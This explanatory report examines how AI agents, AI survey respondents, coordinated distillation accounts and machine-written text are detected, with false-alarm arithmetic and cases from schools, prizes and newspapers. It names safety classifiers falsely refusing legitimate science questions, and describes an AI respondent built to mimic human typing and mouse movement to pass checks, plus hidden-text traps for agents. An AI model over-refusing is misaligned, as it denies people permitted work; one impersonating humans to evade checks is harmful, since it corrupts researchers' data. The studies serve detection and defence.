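Bot detectors usually have two classes, human and bot, and an AI agent may fit neither. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors on recordings of people and simulated traditional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. Adding a third class for agents and training the detectors on examples of it eliminated these errors.

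The new classifier was responding to Playwright, the software that controlled the browser. Playwright doesn't generate the stream of small pointer-movement events that a physical mouse produces. Detection remained perfect even when the agent's cursor followed paths recorded from real people, because those events were still missing. This sign is therefore hard to disguise by imitating human movement, but a change in the automation software could remove it. It also doesn't show whether the agent's purpose is harmful.

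The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, whereas Claude did other tasks, such as reading Wikipedia and filling in forms. The perfect separation could therefore be partly due to the difference in tasks. People who navigate by keyboard or fill in forms with a password manager may also produce few mouse movements or keystrokes, and a site that treated the lack of such activity as proof of automation would wrongly flag them.

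When Choudhary and colleagues used only the straightness of the cursor's path, their classifier labelled every session an agent, so it caught all the agents but also flagged all the people. With two better features, it still caught every agent, and its precision was 0.994. In a test set with about 154 sessions of each class, that works out at one false alarm.

All these methods need time to collect evidence. In *FP-Agent*, results from behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes, while results from behaviour and browser details combined stopped improving after about one minute. A site that has to decide on the first click has much less evidence.

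### AI respondents in online surveys

Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys want to exclude AI agents even when the answers are sensible. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent to test whether researchers could exclude them. For each survey, the program gave OpenAI's o4-mini a record of its earlier answers and an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state. The program also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing.

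The AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. Its answers were also consistent with one another. Reported rent rose with income, for example, and respondents over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports events.

The AI respondent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, so a high score could help identify AI respondents. But it scored 30% when posing as someone without a high-school education and 95.5% as someone with a postgraduate degree. A filter based on this question would therefore miss many AI respondents and flag people who know their capitals.

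Westwood showed that an AI respondent could pass the usual checks, but not how many AI respondents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate has mixed up three situations: a person who uses AI for some answers, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a survey platform. The third has to build a believable history and pass checks across many surveys, which Westwood did not test. One co-author of the reply works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

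#### Measuring false alarms with people in the room

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on false alarms. The researchers gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They gave the same survey to AI agents and to participants on seven online platforms.

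Several tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them, and others because almost no agents failed them. Five tests worked. One measured typing and flagged unusually fast or uniform cadences, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Another used questions that are easy for AI and hard for most people. Two used instructions in transparent text, which a person can't see but an agent may follow. The last was Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how automated a visitor seems.

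The table shows the share of respondents that typing alone flagged, and the share that failed at least one of the five tests.

| Respondents | Typing | Any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
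| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |

Flagging anyone who fails at least one test raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The 2.4% false-positive rate comes from five of 211 people, and it may be slightly too low because Zhang and colleagues used the same people to choose tests with few false alarms.

The share of respondents flagged is not the share that are agents. If π is the true share of agents and f the share flagged, then

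f = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

and so

π = (f − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

With 100% recall and a 2.4% false-positive rate, the estimated share of agents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The Prolific result did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person, so Prolific may have had no agents.

These estimates assume that people behave the same at home as they do in a room with a research assistant. Zhang and colleagues point out that people at home may look up answers or paste text, so the true false-positive rate online could be higher and the share of agents lower. But the tests also missed some surveys completed by agents with human help, catching only 67% of those completed by OpenAI's Atlas. They never caught one agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance, but that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared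 with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn $1.

Prolific's own study found far fewer suspicious responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. It then flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk.

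Zero false alarms in 124 surveys is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.4%, but the larger sample gives a tighter limit. The total flagged includes any false alarms, so if nearly all the 4,800 responses came from people, the false-positive rate among them can't have been much above 1%. The study provides weaker evidence about recall, because it tested the checker on only five AI systems and real agents may behave differently. Prolific funded the study and has not made the checker available to outsiders. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain why its figures are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues.

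#### People who look like bots

The responses that Prolific's checker flagged were mostly inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. The study's lead author thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and were taking surveys for money. A researcher might still want to exclude these people, but a study that counted them as AI would overestimate the number of agents.

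Copying and pasting is similarly ambiguous. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been using a chatbot, but others could have been translating the question or pasting an answer they had drafted elsewhere. Even if a chatbot wrote the answer, a person may have completed the rest of the survey.

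### Coordinated accounts

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many accounts together. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models' answers to train their own models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

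That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Individual requests could also look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern appeared only when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic names several signals:

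- a very large volume of requests about a few capabilities, such as coding or the use of software tools
- highly repetitive prompts
- synchronised timing and identical patterns of use across accounts
- shared payment methods
- links between accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure

It says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" to find these patterns. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies partly by matching metadata to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff and comparing MiniMax's activity with its published product plans.

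Anthropic published no false-positive rate, and one can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many legitimate accounts the systems examined and how many of those they flagged. Strong evidence against the three companies shows that some of the flags were right, but a system can find three real campaigns and still flag many innocent customers.

#### How evidence accumulates

Many weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a request of a certain type is 1.1 times as common in copying campaigns as in normal use. One such request means almost nothing. If the requests are independent, though, their ratios multiply:

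odds after n requests = odds before × 1.1ⁿ

If the odds that an account belongs to a campaign start at 1 to 100,000, it takes about 121 such requests to make them even.

Requests from one account are rarely independent. A company that sorts customer emails may send the same instructions with every email, 10,000 times a day. The repeated instructions are only one piece of evidence, and a detector that counts each repetition separately will soon assign a probability close to 1 to a false conclusion. The same error occurs when a student's style repeatedly triggers an AI-text detector and each flag is counted as new evidence.

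#### Why heavy users stand out

Heavy users are especially exposed when the detector measures only departure from the average. Suppose a user's requests differ from the average by δ on some measure, and individual requests have a standard deviation of σ. After n requests, the user's average lies

z = δ × √n / σ

standard errors from normal. If δ is only a tenth of σ, z is 1 after 100 requests and 10 after 10,000. Nobody matches the average exactly, so with enough requests almost every legitimate user becomes a statistical anomaly.

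A better detector allows for ordinary differences between users. If those have a standard deviation of τ, the formula becomes

z = δ / √(τ² + σ²/n)

With σ = 1, τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, z never exceeds 0.5, however many requests the user makes. But τ has to be estimated from comparable users. If it were estimated from people who chat a few times a week, the detector would still flag a software company that sends requests all night.

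#### Shared networks and chance links

Links between accounts also cause false alarms, because a university or mobile network can put thousands of unrelated people behind one internet address. If five accounts in a copying campaign share an address with 1,995 students, flagging every account at that address gives a precision of 0.25%.

The number of chance matches between accounts also grows quickly, because it depends on the number of pairs. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one in a million chance of matching on both timing and prompt structure, about 5,000 pairs will match by coincidence.

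Requiring several signals at once removes many of these coincidences, but it can still flag customers for whom the signals naturally occur together. Fifty employees of one company, for example, may have accounts that are coordinated for a legitimate reason and share an office network, a payment card, working hours and a standard prompt.

Even when a copying campaign is real, it can be difficult to tell which accounts belong to it. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Blocking an account in such a network could also cut off a customer who had no part in the copying. Traffic alone may not show who is behind an account. Anthropic says it has also strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that people most often used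 to set up fraudulent accounts.

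## What false alarms and missed detections cost

When a detector wrongly flags a text or a request, it usually harms one person, who then has to show that the detector made a mistake. A missed detection affects more people, many of whom never find out, such as the readers of an article that contains an invented fact. False alarms are therefore much easier to document, so their prominence in the news doesn't show that they do more harm.

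### Students

OpenAI released one of the first widely known detectors in January 2023. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company reported that the detector caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. A flag multiplied the odds that a text was machine-written by about 2.9. In a class where 10% of essays were machine-written, about three in four flags would have been false. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

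Schools went on to use other companies' detectors. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* cites a national poll in which more than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used one during the previous school year. The software's price matters less than what happens after it flags a student's work. Broward County in Florida is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, or about 80 cents per student per year.

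NPR describes a Maryland teacher who sent a 17-year-old student a screenshot of a detector's result, which gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector, but the teacher didn't reply and gave her a lower grade. According to the student's mother, the teacher dropped the suspicion after meeting with her in mid-November, about two months later. The school district had not bought the detector and advises teachers against relying on such tools.

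Even if the 30.76% was a true probability, it meant the student had probably written the assignment herself. GPTZero's co-founder told NPR that a score below 50% means a human more likely wrote the text. Turnitin warns that its scores of 20% or lower are less reliable, and that no score should be "the sole basis for adverse actions" against a student. These warnings help only if teachers know about them and follow them.

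The student now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentence they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. At two assignments a week, that would be 36 hours over a 36-week school year.

Even a very low false-positive rate can affect many students over a whole degree. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, cites a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that uses Pangram's claimed rate of one in 10,000. If a student submits n pieces of work, the chance of at least one false alarm is

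1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is about 5% for 500 pieces and 10% for 1,000, Narayanan's range for four years of college. That range seems high unless it includes short pieces such as discussion posts, and with 100 essays the chance would be 1%. The calculation also assumes that instructors check everything and treat every flag as an accusation. If a student's style causes the errors, fewer students would face a false accusation, but those students might face several.

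#### Why some universities dropped detectors

New York University, where Requarth teaches, has disabled Turnitin's AI detection. The University of Texas at Austin prohibits staff from using third-party detectors to evaluate student work, and warns that they could be personally liable for damages if they buy one on a personal credit card. According to Requarth, Berkeley, Yale, MIT and several other universities have also concluded that AI detection is unreliable.

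The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, also recommends against using detectors to assess students. It gives several reasons besides false positives. Uploading an essay shares a student's work, and perhaps private information, with an outside company. A student who has never been through a misconduct case may have to prove their innocence. Instructors may also trust a precise-looking number too much, even when they know its limits.

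Better accuracy would resolve only some of these objections. Even a detector that never made a mistake would send essays to an outside company and could make students feel that their instructors distrust them. The argument about accuracy has already weakened for text written entirely by a model. In April 2026, Requarth added a correction accepting that Pangram is quite accurate on such text from major models, even in short passages, but kept narrower doubts about its errors in real use.

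Broward County keeps its detector because it saves teachers time and gives them a reason to talk to a student, according to NPR. The district says that teachers, not the software, decide whether a student wrote the work. Its practice differs from Kentucky's advice more over whether teachers will treat a score as a starting point than over what the score proves.

### Writers

A false positive is easiest to prove when the text is old. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a test by the science blogger Janelle Shane on excerpts from her 2019 book. A detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had generated one passage, which Shane had written herself three years before ChatGPT's release.

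In most of the disputes of 2026, the writing is harder to date. In May, readers accused Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram later scanned every winning story since 2012 and found at least some AI use in those of three writers, including Nazir's. One of the others, Sharon Aruparayil, told The Independent that only people had worked on her story, and gave the prize's organisers material about its development.

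The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated without using a detector. Its staff interviewed the regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026) announced that the foundation was satisfied the winners had not used AI to write their stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, while the magazine *Granta* ended its partnership to publish the winners (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

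Pangram's scan included a small control of about 55 stories from 2012 to 2022, at five regional winners a year. If the three flagged stories are all more recent, which seems likely, Pangram's false-positive rate on the older ones is probably below about 5%. Three false alarms among a handful of recent winners would then be surprising, but we can't infer from the older stories how Pangram scores human fiction written since chatbots became common. The foundation had evidence about how the stories developed, which detectors don't have, but its statement describes that evidence only in general terms. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the flags from what either side has published.

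A similar dispute followed in October over the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story except an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). Because the excerpt wasn't flagged, a fault affecting the whole file, such as bad text extraction, is a less likely explanation. The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, analysed the metadata of the drafts, and let the award stand. They will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and from publishers who submit stories.

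Some people asked whether critics were unfairly singling out Black authors. That could happen even with a low average false-positive rate, because the rate may be higher for one group and because critics choose whose work to scan.

#### When a flag is right about the text

Even when a detector correctly flags a text, a publisher may penalise the author for someone else's use of AI. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the US release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, which Pangram had flagged. Readers had complained about the prose for months, but Hachette acted only after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use (Publishers Weekly, 2026). Ballard denied using AI and said that an editor she had hired had done so, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). If that account is true, Pangram was right about the text,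 but its score couldn't show who had used AI.

In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) ran Pangram on 310 guest columns published in one month by the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*. Pangram labelled ten as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed using AI for a *Journal* column that Pangram had scored at 100%.

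A column by Dartmouth College's provost also scored 100%, but the provost described using ChatGPT only to refine a few arguments and check grammar. AI was involved, but how much is disputed, so this is neither a proven false positive nor full confirmation of the score.

The consequences of a true positive depend on the publication's rules. The *Journal*'s opinion editor defended Druckenmiller's use of AI and said that what mattered was whether the argument was the contributor's own. The *Times* prohibits AI in drafting guest essays, and the *Post* asks contributors to confirm that they didn't use it. The same finding could therefore reveal a broken agreement at one paper and lead to no action at another.

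Writers can lose work without any public accusation. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client rejected a sample because several detectors had flagged it. The client confirmed using detectors but attributed the decision to experience and fit, so it isn't clear that McGraw lost the job because of the flags. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

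### The newspaper audit

The most disputed use of Pangram in journalism is a study of whole newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed. The combined rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Four of the eight researchers worked for Pangram, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*.

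False positives are unlikely to explain the overall result. The study cites a false-positive rate of 0.08% from Jabarian and Imas. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 150 of the articles, but it flagged roughly 17,000.

A comparison with GPTZero shows why a reliable total can still contain many doubtful verdicts. Russell and colleagues took 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the first group and 78.4% of the second. Suppose that GPTZero was right in every disagreement and that the same rates held for the whole collection. Leaving the mixed articles aside, the AI-generated share would be

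0.052 × 0.784 + 0.909 × 0.016 ≈ 5.5%

This is almost the same as Pangram's 5.2%, because the false alarms and missed detections nearly cancel. But under this assumption, more than a fifth of Pangram's "AI-generated" labels would be wrong. The assumption is deliberately harsh, since Russell and colleagues think the disagreements came mostly from how the two detectors treat mixed text.

Translation could also have caused errors, since Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, compared with 8% of those in English. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, then scanned the translations with Pangram. The average AI score fell by 13%, so machine translation seems more likely to hide AI use from Pangram than to create false alarms. The test didn't cover other translation systems or human translators.

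#### The objection about repeated scans

The study also examined 44,803 opinion pieces and published a database with verdicts on individual articles. James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* scanned three of the flagged pieces again on Pangram's public website. Requarth reports the results and the replies of the people who had written them:

| Verdict in the database | Taranto's scan | Author's account |
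|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output |
| AI-generated | 44% AI | Doesn't use AI |
| Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, but has stopped |

Taranto considered the inconsistency enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram. A change in the detector between scans or small differences between the copies of the text could explain it. The revised study reports that Pangram 3.2 gave labels consistent with those from version 2.0, which the researchers had used, but it doesn't explain these three results. Three pieces are too few to show how common such reversals are, but the verdict on each writer's work depended on which scan a reader saw.

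Russell, the study's lead author, replied that the researchers "report trends at an aggregate level" and don't accuse anyone of using AI. The study includes a similar disclaimer. Requarth finds this hard to accept, because the study listed people by name beside their labels and Russell invited readers on social media to search the database for "AI slop". Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, had also posted verdicts on named journalists. Pangram's 2024 technical report, which Spero co-wrote, discourages relying on its classifier alone to decide plagiarism cases.

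The error rate supports some of this criticism. Pangram flagged just under 1% of the opinion pieces, or about 430. A false-positive rate of 0.08% would account for about 36 of these flags, or one in 12, each against a named writer. The proportion could be higher because most of the flags were "mixed" verdicts, which caused many more false alarms than "AI" verdicts in the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied.

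### Legitimate users blocked by AI services

Wrongly blocking a request to an AI service usually harms the user less than a false accusation of cheating would, because most people can rephrase a question or look elsewhere. But an error rate that seems negligible for single questions matters more when an AI agent makes many requests to finish one job. If each request has a 0.05% chance of a false refusal and the errors are independent, a job with 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of at least one.

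In practice, false positives cluster by subject, so most jobs would finish without interruption, but a chemist's or security researcher's job might stop repeatedly. With a 5% false-positive rate on specialist questions, ten requests would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption. Published error rates, such as the 26% of graduate-level science questions that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged, don't measure how many hours researchers lost, or how many gave up on a project or moved to another model.

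One possible remedy is verified access, in which a provider checks who users are and where they work, then lets approved users ask questions that its classifiers would otherwise block. The cost rule for thresholds supports this if approved users are less likely to make harmful requests. If approval lowers the odds of a harmful request by a factor of 100, the provider should require 100 times as much evidence from the classifier before blocking one.

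Impostors have more reason than anyone else to seek approval, as Anthropic's experience with fraudulent educational and security research accounts shows. Stricter checks would keep out more impostors but would also exclude some independent researchers and students who have no employer to vouch for them. Users also have to give up some privacy.

Imperfect filters can also delay access for everybody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Holding a model back prevents all public misuse of it, but also all legitimate public use. A more accurate filter would therefore misjudge fewer requests and could also allow an earlier release.

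### What misses cost

When machine-written text isn't filtered out, editors and other reviewers have to deal with it. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily closed to new work. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR that his workload had risen by about 30%. Clarke doesn't screen submissions with a detector, so that increase reflects the work of reading everything, and a detector with low recall would remove only part of it. The closure also kept honest writers from submitting stories.

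AI-generated news harms readers most clearly when it is wrong. Russell and colleagues checked articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found invented claims in 41% of them, 8.2 times the rate for articles labelled human. If the 41% held for every article in the collection labelled AI-generated, about 4,000 articles from that summer would contain an invented claim. AI may not account for the whole difference, since small papers publish more AI text and probably have fewer people to check facts.

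Readers had little chance of knowing which articles to doubt. Only seven of 200 flagged articles disclosed any AI use, and 186 of the 200 outlets in the sample had no public policy on it. According to Jewish World Review, the *Journal* added no note to Druckenmiller's column even after he confirmed using AI.

The newsletter platform Substack now lets readers scan posts for AI-generated text with Pangram. Co-founder Chris Best argued that doubts about whether writing is real undermine trust in all authors, including those who use AI thoughtfully. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes a critic who called the result "guilty until proven human". The feature gives readers information they would otherwise lack, but it also lets anyone publicly flag a post without first asking the writer for drafts.

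In schools, missed detections make enforcement unequal, because a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer is easier to catch than one who disguises it. The University of Kentucky's CELT also warns of a "scrutiny asymmetry effect", in which instructors closely examine flagged work and ignore the rest. Honest students then compete for grades with students whose cheating went undetected. Raising the detection threshold protects more honest students from false accusations but does nothing about this unfair competition.

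Misses by a safety classifier can have far worse consequences, and a person who wants harmful help can try again. If a classifier blocks 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which passes 50% at the 14th attempt. In practice, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because someone may repeat a method that always fails or learn from each refusal. Repeated attempts also give the provider more evidence against the account. A 5% miss rate is therefore more dangerous if the provider judges each message separately and forgets the previous flags. Getting past the classifier doesn't guarantee a useful answer, but for a weapon that could kill many people, even a small chance of success has a large expected cost.

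### Drafts, interviews and other evidence

Human review can catch some false alarms before they cause harm. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio, runs every essay through GPTZero and looks more closely if the score is above 50%. He checks how long the student spent writing and how many edits the student made, then asks the student about any essay that still looks suspicious. Grady told NPR that about 75% of students who have used AI admit it, and that he lets them rewrite the essay for less credit.

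A version history is useful evidence, but some honest students can't produce a convincing one and some dishonest students can. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, the detector correctly flagged 950 and wrongly flagged 90. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of honest students can produce a convincing history, and so can 10% of the others.

| Flagged students | Convincing history | No convincing history |
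|---|---|---|
| Wrote the essay | 81 | 9 |
| Used a model | 95 | 855 |

If the school acts only against students without a convincing version history, it spares 81 of the 90 honest students and lets 95 dishonest ones go. The precision of its accusations rises from 91% to 99%. But the other nine honest students are worse off, because the missing history now counts as a second piece of evidence against them. They may have written on paper or in a program that doesn't save old versions.

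Checking the 1,040 flagged essays would also take 520 hours, at half an hour each. The Commonwealth Foundation took about a month to review its regional winners, and NeurIPS organisers gave some authors about two weeks to provide drafts. University of Kentucky CELT points out that asking every student to document the writing process can distract from the assignment and take up too much of an instructor's time. Instructors who watch students write don't have to reconstruct what happened, but this doesn't suit a long research essay.

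Screening all the entries with a detector and investigating only those it flags would reduce this work. Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one false alarm among the Commonwealth prize's 7,806 entries, compared with 78 at a rate of 1%. Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the organisers don't screen entries this way, partly because the stories are unpublished. Uploading them to a detector would raise questions of consent and ownership, so even a very accurate detector might not be acceptable.

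Drafts may contain private material, such as abandoned ideas, comments from friends or facts about the writer's life, and an editing history can show when and how someone works. An institution could ask for drafts only after a detector flags a text, limit who sees them and delete them afterwards on a set date. It could also tell writers in advance what to keep, because they can't recreate missing drafts after an accusation.

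Clarke told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation." Magazines already turn down stories for many reasons, so a private rejection does far less harm to an innocent writer than a public charge of cheating. But a writer who never learns that a detector caused the rejection can't offer drafts as evidence, and may be rejected again by the next magazine that uses the same detector.
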